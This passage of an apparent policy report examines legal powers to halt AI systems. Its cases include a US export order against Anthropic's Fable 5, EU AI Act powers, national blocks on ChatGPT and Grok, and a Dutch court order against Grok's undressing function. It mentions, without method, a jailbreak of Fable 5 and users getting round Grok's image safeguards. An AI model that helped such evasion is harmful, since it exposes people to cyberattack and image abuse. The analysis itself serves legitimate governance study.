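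The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful by mistakenly blocking more ordinary programming requests. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier. Within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. These complaints were scattered, and biology had been restricted since the launch. Anthropic did not disclose how many harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot weigh the lost usefulness against the harm prevented.

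### The legal basis and why lawyers dispute it

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might go to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule.

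The main dispute is whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export. The model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the user receives only an answer. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department could already control it.

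The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer which helps someone carry out a cyberattack may itself be controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular answers.

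The order also went beyond the countries in the military intelligence rule to cover every foreign person in the world, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government a factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on those grounds.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", while Rozenshtein called the authority plausible. These views are closer than they sound, because the strength of the government's argument varies across the order. It has a good argument for controlling the weights themselves, and therefore for barring foreign employees who handle them. It has a much weaker one for cutting off ordinary customers, which is the part of the order that caused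 the worldwide shutdown.

### An unpublished order is hard to review

The Commerce Department normally sends "is informed" letters in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used them to stop American companies from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Secrecy does little harm in those cases, because the recipient is nearly the only company that has to obey the letter. But the June letter took a product away from people all over the world, who learned the letter's wording only when journalists obtained copies several days later.

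Even then, the letter gave a legal category of risk without the facts behind it. Anthropic could not show that the government had made a factual mistake without knowing what the government believed, and other developers could not tell which abilities or faults would bring them a similar letter. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests were behind the order, whether other models had the same ability, what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. The government could have answered most of these questions on the first day in a published order.

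Courts had little time to act. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it said the shutdown was causing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. A court usually won't suspend an order that is no longer in force, although Legion could point out that he had reserved the right to reimpose it. A government that issues an order suddenly and withdraws it within three weeks may therefore never have to defend it in court.

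In July, Kessler told members of Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they bypassed the voluntary route for new models. President Trump had set up that route on 2 June in an executive order that lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but one person told Axios that the Fable 5 letter had created a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI's behaviour supports this view, because in late June the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

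### Was the government right to act first?

Officials had a credible warning from Amazon, which knew the model well and had little reason to exaggerate because it had invested at least $13bn in Anthropic. Anthropic had a financial interest in keeping the model available and, according to the government, had refused to repair or pause it. A foreign intelligence service that found a bypass would not announce it, so waiting for proof of misuse could have meant waiting until after an attack. The halt was also less disruptive than a later one would have been, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

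By this argument, a halt can be justified even when the predicted harm is unlikely. To use invented figures, if 19 days without the models cost $200m and the feared attack on the banking system would cost $50bn, removing a 0.4 per cent chance of the attack would justify the halt. Officials could reasonably have put the risk that high on Friday afternoon.

One argument against the order is that a halt may not remove the risk. If attackers could get nearly the same help from other models, the halt might prevent only a twentieth of the expected loss, and the chance of an attack would have to be above 8 per cent to justify the halt. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could reproduce Amazon's findings, and testing this would take hours. The order was also poorly targeted, because it restricted only foreigners even though a jailbreak works equally well for American criminals.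 Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objected mainly to the lack of a reasoned and transparent process. This objection holds even if the danger was real, because a government that can withdraw a product by private letter can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

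Halting Fable 5 over the first weekend is fairly easy to defend if the evidence was as serious as officials said, but keeping it offline for 19 days is much harder to defend without published test results. Officials could have ordered a halt of two or three days, asked CAISI to compare the jailbroken model with its rivals, and extended the order only if the comparison showed a substantial difference.

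### What the European Union can order

European law sets out more of the procedure in advance. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind Fable 5, and for AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. The Digital Services Act also lets regulators act faster against very large online platforms.

| Power | Evidence required | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93: general-purpose models | For mitigation, an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU | No fixed limit |
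| AI Act, Article 79: AI systems | Sufficient reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, then an evaluation that finds a breach of the Act | At most 15 working days for the company to correct the breach, counted from the authority's demand |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70: very large platforms and search engines | An apparent breach, and urgency because users risk serious damage | No fixed limit, but the Commission must first open proceedings |

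Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines systemic risk broadly as a risk from the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market or spread widely through society. The Commission's AI Office has to evaluate the model before requesting mitigation. It can test the model directly or appoint independent experts. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert.

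Article 93 sets no separate standard of evidence for withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission may request either where "necessary and appropriate", so in practice it would probably rely on the same kind of evaluation. The Act is clearer about what the Commission must show to demand a mitigation, such as a better filter, than about what it must show to have the model removed.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce the systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. If this procedure had been applied to Fable 5, Anthropic could have offered its new classifier and its promise to report malicious activity as commitments. The Commission could then have fined the company for breaking them, and would have had less need to threaten another shutdown.

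This procedure is slower than the American letter. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. A company that received notice on 12 June would have had until at least 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return. The Commission has had the Article 93 power only since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used it.

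Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it sets a deadline for the company to correct the fault or withdraw the system. If the company does neither, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. The Act's duties take effect in stages over several years, and an authority can only find breaches of those already in force. The power is new, and there is no well-known example of its use against an AI system.

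Perez points out that a system can comply with the Act and still be dangerous. In that case, Article 82 lets the authority demand whatever measures are needed to remove the risk. He also finds a gap between these powers and the Act's best-known provision on stopping, which requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The company using the system must assign somebody to press it, but no public authority can order that person to do so. An authority can still require that a system in use be disabled, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling.

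Article 70 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order interim measures that resemble a temporary injunction. The Commission can impose them for a limited period on the basis of an apparent breach, before it has completed its investigation. But the power applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can cover a chatbot built into such a platform, such as Grok on X, but not a hospital's diagnostic assistant.

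In 2024 the Commission used Article 70 to get a result without issuing an order. TikTok had introduced an app in France and Spain that paid users small rewards for watching videos, and the Commission feared that it would be addictive, especially for children. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It also promised not to bring them back, and in August the Commission made that promise legally binding. The Commission was acting on predicted harm, although the product wasn't an AI model. In January 2026 it opened proceedings against X over sexualised images made with Grok, and it could again use interim measures.

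### Restoring access on conditions: Italy, Malaysia and Indonesia

Before lifting a halt, an authority has to decide what counts as proof that the problem is under control. Three countries have lifted halts on well-known chatbots, and all three accepted less than a full test.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI told people too little about how it used their data and had no legal basis for training on it, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. The order covered people by location rather than nationality, so OpenAI, unlike Anthropic in 2026, could limit the shutdown to one country.

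Twelve days after its order, the Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had made changes that anyone could check online. It had published a fuller privacy notice, created a form for people to object to the use of their data for training, and added a screen where users declared that they were old enough.

OpenAI's changes were weaker evidence that the underlying problems had gone. A child could click the age declaration as easily as an adult. OpenAI said it was not yet technically able to correct false statements about people, and offered to delete the data instead. The Garante accepted this and gave the company until the end of September to introduce a proper age check. It closed its investigation only in December 2024, with a €15m fine that OpenAI said it would appeal. The provisional order therefore affected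 users about 20 months before the authority reached a final view.

Indonesia blocked access to Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people with it. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Both governments had strong evidence that the harm was likely to continue, because it had already occurred. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI earlier that month, and complained that the companies' replies showed they relied mainly on users to report harmful images.

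Each government could order internet providers to block the service, so neither needed the developer's cooperation. Determined users can get around a block, but it makes casual use much harder.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after xAI had tightened its restrictions on images. The regulator said it would continue to monitor the service and that X had added safety measures. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after its communications ministry accepted a letter from X describing the company's measures. The ministry said the return was conditional and that it would block Grok again if it found further violations. Neither authority is known to have published a test of how often the new restrictions failed.

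| Case | Time out of service | What the authority accepted | What it left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | About 4 weeks | Visible changes to notices, forms and the age screen | A proper age check |
| Grok in Malaysia | 12 days | X's additional safety measures | Continued monitoring |
| Grok in Indonesia | 22 days | A letter from X describing its measures | Further checks, with a new block if X broke the rules |
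| Fable 5 in the United States | 19 days | A new classifier, an evaluation of the risks and promises to cooperate | Protocols for future models |

Italy's terms were the easiest for outsiders to follow because the Garante published its conditions with dates, but most of them concerned what OpenAI had to display or offer. For image generation, a better test would have been easy to run. A few officials with ordinary accounts could have spent an afternoon each month asking Grok for forbidden images of consenting volunteers.

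### What forty AI laws, standards and policies leave open

These governments largely had to decide the restart terms themselves. Seven of the forty instruments that Perez examined contain binding duties or powers to stop something, and their triggers differ greatly.

| Law | Who can or must act | What triggers a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, national authorities and the companies that use a system | A risk or a breach |
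| South Korea's informatization law | Any company that receives a request from the head of a central agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's AI law | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of safety duties, found by an investigation |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it |
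| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A developer that has licensed its system to another company | The other company disables the system's ability to label its output as AI-made |

Only some of these provisions allow action based on a forecast alone. South Korea's informatization law is the clearest, because it allows a shutdown before anyone gets hurt. Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, since it gives the power to the central government as a whole and makes no particular office responsible for using it. Vietnam's law normally requires a serious incident first, but if a system was already running when the law took effect in March 2026, the authorities can ask for it to be suspended if it poses a risk of serious harm. California's provision has almost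 nothing to do with danger. It requires the developer to revoke the other company's licence within 96 hours, but the same system keeps running for everyone else.

Perez concludes that none of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Some cover parts of this. China's 2026 rules require a provider that stops its service because of a security threat to store the records, which investigators would need to find the cause. Vietnamese agencies can require a reassessment of the system, but no law specifies what the result must be before the system may return to service.

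The survey leaves out some powers that governments use, because Perez counted only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. He excluded traffic laws that let officials take a self-driving car off the road, for example. The same choice excludes the export, data protection and communications laws behind the shutdowns of Fable 5, ChatGPT and Grok. So governments can stop AI systems more often than a count of seven suggests. But these laws weren't written for AI, which helps explain why an order meant for foreign military intelligence cut off Americans' access to a coding assistant.

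The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap in the United States. According to Perez, the bill would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these. This choice would have been useful in June, when suspending one pattern of use might have dealt with the jailbreak while everyone kept the rest of Fable 5. Officials can state the terms of a restart without a new law, either by writing them into the order or by publishing them soon afterwards as the Garante did.

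## Summary court proceedings: the Dutch order against Grok

A private organisation can ask a court to stop an AI system without waiting for a regulator. In February 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, asked an Amsterdam judge to stop the chatbot Grok from undressing people in pictures. Five weeks later it obtained an order against xAI, which develops Grok, and two companies behind the social network X. The judge had no testing staff and held only one hearing, so the result depended largely on whether xAI's account of its safeguards was believable.

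### How kort geding works

In Dutch summary proceedings, called *kort geding* or "short case", a single judge hears the case, often within weeks. The claimant must show an urgent interest, meaning that it cannot reasonably wait for a full trial. The foundation Offlimits pointed out in its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) that its earlier full case against a pornography site had taken more than two years, although it had asked only for a ban. The judge can refuse to issue an order if the dispute is too complicated to assess quickly.

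The judge forms a provisional view of what a court would probably decide after a full trial. The claimant has to make its facts plausible, which is easier than proving them. The ordinary rules of evidence do not strictly apply, and there is seldom time for witnesses or a court-appointed expert, so the judge works mainly from documents and a short hearing. The judge also weighs the interests of both sides, much as an American judge compares the harm from granting an injunction with the harm from refusing it.

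A Dutch judge can back the order with a penalty, which the defendant must pay to the claimant, not the state, if it disobeys. The loser normally has four weeks to appeal, and either side can start a full case, in which the court may decide differently. If the judge has made the order enforceable at once, the defendant must obey it in the meantime, which can be more than a year. Offlimits won a summary order against the pornography site xHamster in April 2023, and the appeal court did not confirm it until June 2024.

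### The image-editing function and xAI's safeguards

The judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026) sets out the facts. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit pictures posted on the platform. Many used it to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, analysed a sample and estimated that users made about 3 million sexualised images in the first 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

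xAI and X responded with several safeguards in January:

| Date | What the companies said they had done | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 January | Filtered out requests for sexual images of minors, including attempts to evade the filters | Grok inside X and the website grok.com |
| About 9 January | Let only paying users make images | Grok's account on X |
| 14 January | Stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, such as bikinis | Grok's account on X |
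| By 20 January | Tightened the limits on images of real people in revealing clothes, worldwide | Grok inside X, grok.com and Grok's account on X |

On 16 January The Guardian reported that its journalists could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and post these on X. This showed a gap in the measure of 14 January, but the article predated the stricter limits of 20 January, so Offlimits needed newer evidence on whether those limits worked.

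### From the demand letter to the hearing

Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop generating and distributing these images. They did not comply, and on 19 February Offlimits asked the court for an urgent hearing. The court set a date the same day, and Offlimits served the summons on 24 February. The European Commission had opened an investigation in January, but Offlimits thought regulators were acting too slowly for the pace of the harm, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026).

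The foundation sued partly on behalf of people who might become victims later. Dutch law lets a nonprofit foundation do this for a public purpose, without naming the people it represents. This makes it easier to ask a court to prevent harm, because people whose photographs have not yet been misused have little reason to sue. The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate. The judge rejected this because the companies had not answered the demand letter and had offered a meeting only after receiving the summons.

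In a letter dated 6 March, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse images. The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests had shown otherwise, but gave no details. The lawyers wrote back the same day to ask which account and tool Offlimits had used, exactly what it had typed and when, and what the result was, so that xAI could investigate.

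After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again. It uploaded a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video that placed him in a sexualised context without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits sent this and other examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing. It said making illegal images was still easy with both free and paid accounts.

The judge described the denial and the test as happening on the same day, but elsewhere the judgment dates the letter containing the denial three days earlier. The discrepancy hardly affects the reasoning, because the companies maintained their denial at the hearing.

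Their lawyers also argued that xAI could not eliminate every kind of abuse. Metro's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) quotes them, in Dutch, as saying "There will always be users who get round security measures." They added that the user makes the image and Grok is only the tool. Cyprus Mail reports that xAI did not think it should pay for what malicious users do.

### How one test created reasonable doubt

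A single video was enough because xAI had claimed that Grok could not make such content at all. It would have been weak evidence against a claim that the safeguards stop 999 out of 1,000 requests, especially since the judgment does not record how many attempts Offlimits needed.

The judge also found faults in xAI's account that were unrelated to the video. xAI said that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse images, but also that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. The measures of 4 and 20 January covered Grok inside X and on the website, but apparently not the separate Grok app. The companies admitted that they had never tested requests that gave a minor's age, because such requests are illegal. That is a good reason not to run the test, but it left them without evidence for their claim that Grok could not produce such images.

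The companies said they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok inside X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient. Both sides could have reported their results correctly, because image generators can respond differently to the same request, Offlimits may have accessed Grok another way, or xAI may have fixed the fault in the meantime. None of these explanations would mean that the safeguards had worked on 9 March.

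The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits submitted images of an invented girl whom it described as about 14. Her age could not be established because she was not real, and the judge left open whether the images were illegal. The judge still concluded that users could test the limits of what Grok would make, and that doubt remained about the safeguards for children too. This part of the decision rests more on the companies' failure to remove that doubt than on Offlimits' evidence.

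### Who had to prove what

A claimant in a Dutch court normally has to prove the facts it relies on, and the judge did not formally reverse that rule. Offlimits first had to show it was plausible that Grok still helped users create unlawful images, and it did so with the video. The companies then had to provide concrete evidence that their measures worked, and the judge found they had not. Robbert Hoving, the director of Offlimits, put this more bluntly when he told Cyprus Mail that "the burden is on the company".

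In practice, xAI, which wanted to keep the function running, had to show that its safeguards worked. This was sensible because xAI had the logs and Offlimits did not, so outsiders could not check its assurance. A modest claim with figures would have been harder to refute than a categorical denial. xAI could have shown how many requests it blocked on each route into Grok, or admitted that some got through and explained how quickly it dealt with them. It could also have brought in an outside tester.

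The judgment in Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) uses the phrase *gerede twijfel*, or reasonable doubt. Doubt about the safeguards counted against the company that offered them, whereas in a criminal trial reasonable doubt protects the accused. The judge did not say how much doubt is reasonable, so another developer cannot tell what failure rate would have been low enough.

xAI's argument about its users did not help it. The judge held that a court can order a company to prevent misuse without first deciding whether the company is liable for it, and that xAI was the right party to address because it controls what Grok can make. The legal grounds were fairly ordinary. Undressing images of real people breach the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and helping to generate child sexual abuse images breaches the general duty of care in Dutch civil law.

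Offlimits had also relied on *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling in which the EU's highest court made online platforms responsible for sensitive personal data in their users' posts. The Amsterdam judge did not cite *Russmedia*, but Jahangir writes that the court applied the same logic and took it further, since Grok generates the content itself. Later courts may use the judgment that way.

### How doubt about the safeguards made the case urgent

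The judge had justified doubts that xAI's safeguards had stopped Grok from making unlawful images. New victims could therefore appear at any time, which made the case urgent. If the safeguards had worked, Offlimits could have waited for a full trial. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) also attributes the finding of urgency to doubts about the safeguards.

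The judge therefore relied on the same doubt for both the ban and the finding of urgency. The judge never estimated how much harm Grok was still causing in March, which is the weakness of this approach. The figure of 3 million images covers a period before most of the safeguards. The finding of urgency would have been the same whether Grok was producing thousands of unlawful images a day by March or only a handful.

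The judgment contains no separate weighing of interests. The judge had little need for one, because the companies said that they shared Offlimits' aims and already prohibited such images. They also claimed to have made the content impossible, and the judge remarked that they would owe no penalties if that was true. Given xAI's assurance, the order seemed to place almost no burden on the companies.

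A company facing a penalty of €100,000 a day will probably set its filters to refuse many harmless requests too, such as a shop's request to show a model in its new swimwear. This loss is small compared with the abuse. But the argument for the order would not work for a function with large legitimate benefits, such as finding flaws in software, because a judge would have to compare the harm from allowing the function with the harm from restricting it.

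### Part forecast, part proven harm

Most of the harm that Offlimits wanted to prevent had already happened. Users had made sexualised images on a huge scale, and nobody disputed that Grok had been able to make them. The judge only had to predict that xAI's new safeguards would fail often enough to matter. This is much easier than predicting an unseen kind of harm, such as the attack on the banking system that American officials feared from Fable 5.

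Some of the harm to Dutch people was inferred. Offlimits had received many recent reports from victims of fake nude images, but it usually could not tell which program had made them. It argued that a tool used on this scale must have produced many Dutch victims. This is very likely, since the Netherlands has about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, and 0.2 per cent of 3 million images is 6,000. The true number could be well below that, because some of the images showed invented people or people who had agreed, but it is unlikely to be zero.

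The case is therefore weak support for halting a system on a forecast alone. It better supports the narrower principle that, after serious harm, a developer should have to show that its repair works if it wants to keep the function in service. The judge also asked for more than the governments of Indonesia and Malaysia did when they restored Grok based largely on X's own description of its measures.

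### What the judge ordered

The order treats the three companies separately. X Corp. is the American company behind X, and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), based in Ireland, runs the platform in Europe.

| Company | What the judge banned |
|---|---|
| xAI | Generating or distributing sexual images with a function that wholly or partly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent |
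| xAI | Making, distributing, offering, publicly displaying or possessing sexual images in the Netherlands with a function that generates what Dutch law defines as child pornography |
| X Corp. | Offering Grok as part of X for as long as Grok breaks the ban on undressing |
| XIUC | Offering Grok as part of X for as long as Grok breaks either ban |

Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how. The judge set no deadline for this. Jahangir mentions ten working days, but that is the period Offlimits requested in its summons.

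A company that disobeys the order owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10m. The cap applies to each company, so the three together could owe up to €30m. The order took effect immediately, and the companies had to pay legal costs of €2,226.57.

The bans on xAI are a restriction, because people can still use Grok for everything else. The bans on X Corp. and XIUC are a conditional halt. If Grok still undresses Dutch residents, the two companies have to remove all of Grok from X, including functions unrelated to images. This gives them a strong reason to make sure xAI obeys. But the judge named nobody to decide whether Grok is still undressing Dutch residents, so Offlimits and the companies may disagree about whether X has to remove it.

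### Why the order reached beyond the Netherlands

The ban on undressing protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. If somebody in Brazil uploads a photograph of a woman who lives in Utrecht, Grok must not generate an image that undresses her. Grok cannot determine from a photograph where a person lives, so xAI can be sure of complying only if it blocks the function for photographs of anyone. The day after the ruling, Offlimits (2026) announced that xAI could no longer offer the function anywhere in the world.

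Metro, by contrast, reported that the judge had refused to impose a worldwide ban. Both descriptions are partly right. Offlimits had asked for a ban covering "at least" people living in the Netherlands, and the judge limited it to them, so making an undressed image of a Canadian in Canada does not break the order. The order has a worldwide effect because xAI cannot separate the two cases, much as an American order about foreigners made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone.

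The other ban covers only child sexual abuse images that xAI makes or offers in the Netherlands, so the company could more easily limit its compliance to users there. The judge found that a Dutch court has no power over images of invented people that circulate outside the country, so X Corp., which does not offer X in the Netherlands, has to remove Grok only if the ban on undressing is breached.

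### Can any image generator obey a ban on outcomes?

Read literally, the order bans a result, so a single unlawful image would breach it. No developer can guarantee that a system that still edits pictures of people will never produce one. If users again made 270,000 attempts a day and the filters stopped 99.9 per cent of them, Grok would still produce about 270 unlawful images a day.

A supporter of the ruling can answer that xAI can also comply by removing Grok's ability to edit photographs of people, a function many chatbots work without. Offlimits also argued that xAI had chosen to create much of the risk, since Grok had a "Spicy" mode for sexual images. Offlimits said that in its own earlier tests, Grok had refused requests that named a child of nine or younger but not those that named somewhat older children. It argued that if xAI could set a limit at one age, it could set the limit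 at 18.

This answer is convincing for undressing. xAI's customers would lose little if Grok refused to make anyone in an uploaded photograph less clothed. For child sexual abuse images, a legal limit of, say, one failure in 10,000 would permit xAI to produce some, and no judge is likely to allow that. A ban on outcomes makes much less sense for an ability people need. For example, a judge who banned every harmful answer from a coding assistant would in effect be shutting it down.

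Because the judge banned images made with "the functionality" that undresses people, xAI could argue that it no longer offers such a function if only a skilled user can force an occasional image out of Grok. A Dutch court can also reduce or cancel a penalty when the defendant cannot possibly comply. To rely on this rule, xAI would have to explain why it could not switch off the editing of photographs of people.

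The penalty also does not increase with the size of a breach. xAI owes €100,000 for each day of breach, whether Grok makes one unlawful image that day or 10,000. Cutting the number from 10,000 to 10 would protect nearly all the victims but would not reduce the penalty. After 100 days of breaches a company reaches its €10m cap, and Offlimits would have to ask a court for a new penalty. At the exchange rate Cyprus Mail used, €10m is about 0.06 per cent of the $20bn that, according to the summons, xAI raised from investors in January. Hoving recognised the problem and said that higher fines could follow if these proved too low.

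A judge could avoid some of these difficulties by ordering a particular design. For example, the order could require xAI to refuse every request to show a person in an uploaded photograph wearing less clothing, however the request reaches Grok, and to fix any reported gap within 24 hours. xAI could meet those terms, and testers could check that it had. But the judge would have to choose the technical measure after one hearing, and users might find a way round it that nobody in the courtroom had considered.

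### Was one test enough?

The video was good evidence that xAI's denial was wrong, though it gave little indication of how often xAI's safeguards failed. That seems acceptable for a temporary order that burdened legitimate users so little. If the order had threatened a hospital's main diagnostic tool, a judge should have asked how many attempts the testers had made and whether someone else could repeat the result.

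It is more debatable whether Offlimits treated the companies fairly. On 9 March they asked for details of its tests, but they received examples only the day before the hearing. A company that knows the exact prompt used in a test can fix the fault sooner, which protects people. Hoving objected to the companies' demand for details in Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*, saying that the public are not guinea pigs in a social experiment and that adjusting individual commands does not solve the problem.

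He also has a point about evidence, because if Offlimits had handed over its prompts early, xAI could have blocked those exact words and shown the judge a test that Grok passed. The two sides could have solved this by giving the prompts to a neutral expert, who would try them and variations that neither side had seen. For child sexual abuse images, only a body with legal permission could run such a test.

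### Who checks compliance

The companies send their written explanation to Offlimits, which has to decide whether to believe it. The judge did not appoint an independent tester or give Offlimits access to xAI's logs or filters. The companies could satisfy this part of the order with another description of their safeguards, even though the judge had just found their earlier descriptions inadequate.

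If Offlimits finds a breach, it can claim the penalty. xAI can then go back to court to stop the collection, and the burden of proof would return to Offlimits, which would have to show that Grok broke the order on particular days. Screenshots that created reasonable doubt in March might not prove a breach on ten separate days in May.

Offlimits also receives any money that the companies owe, and Hoving said he would spend it on further lawsuits. This gives a small foundation a reason to keep testing and the means to pay for it. Because Offlimits benefits financially from finding failures, a court would find an independent tester more persuasive.

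### What happened afterwards

Hoving was "100 per cent certain" that Grok's makers would appeal, and the usual period for doing so ended in late April. Searches of public sources have found no report of an appeal, a penalty payment or a later test of compliance, although any of these could have happened without publicity. It is therefore unclear whether the order changed what Grok does.

xAI has continued to hold users responsible. In July it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly making child sexual abuse images with Grok, its first case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*. In an American lawsuit that autumn, xAI said that its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, as The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*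 (2026) reports. It had also begun to sue users for evading those protections. If its allegations are true, some users did get past them, though this may have happened before the Dutch order.

In July, after the Dutch order, the British MP Jess Asato also went to court, asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). An EU-wide ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce the ones it had. The Amsterdam judge ruled under existing law 35 days after Offlimits' request. The European Commission's investigation, which covers much more than one function, was still open after ten months.

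## American courts and requests to stop harm that has not happened

In the Dutch case, reasonable doubt about xAI's safeguards was enough for an order. That usually isn't enough in an American court, because the party seeking a halt must show that serious harm is likely. In 2026, claimants asked American judges for orders ranging from blocking one man's ChatGPT account to stopping OpenAI from developing new models.

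### The federal test and two state versions

The Supreme Court set out the current federal test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because the noise can injure whales. The Court held that a claimant must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
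- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends if the judge refuses the order;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours the order;
- the order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and removed the two restrictions the Navy had challenged. It thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a likely injury to the whales, so it did not decide whether injury was likely. It relied heavily on senior officers' statements about the need for such training. Justice Ginsburg dissented, partly because the Navy's own assessment predicted hundreds of physical injuries to marine mammals.

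State courts apply their own tests, which can be easier for a public authority to meet.

| Court | What the claimant must show | When a public authority asks |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | All four points in *Winter* | The same four points, unless a statute sets another test |
| Florida | A substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, no adequate remedy such as damages, and a public interest in the order | Courts have presumed irreparable harm when the authority is enforcing the law |
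| California | A chance of winning, and more harm to the claimant from a refusal than to the defendant from an order; strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other | If a law provides for injunctions and the authority will probably win, judges presume that the public's harm is greater, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm |

Under the presumptions in Florida and California, a state that can show a probable breach of its consumer law may not have to prove that anyone will soon be hurt. But it still needs a law that covers the conduct, which is easier to find for misleading advertisements than for training a model.

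### What counts as likely harm

The *Winter* test requires harm to be "likely" however large the possible loss is, whereas the injunction formula multiplies the probability of the loss by its size. Judges rarely give a percentage for "likely", but suppose one takes it to mean more than 50 per cent. In the earlier worked example, a halt costing $20m would prevent 80 per cent of a possible $2bn loss. If the chance of that loss were 40 per cent, the halt would prevent an expected $640m of harm, but this judge would still refuse the order.

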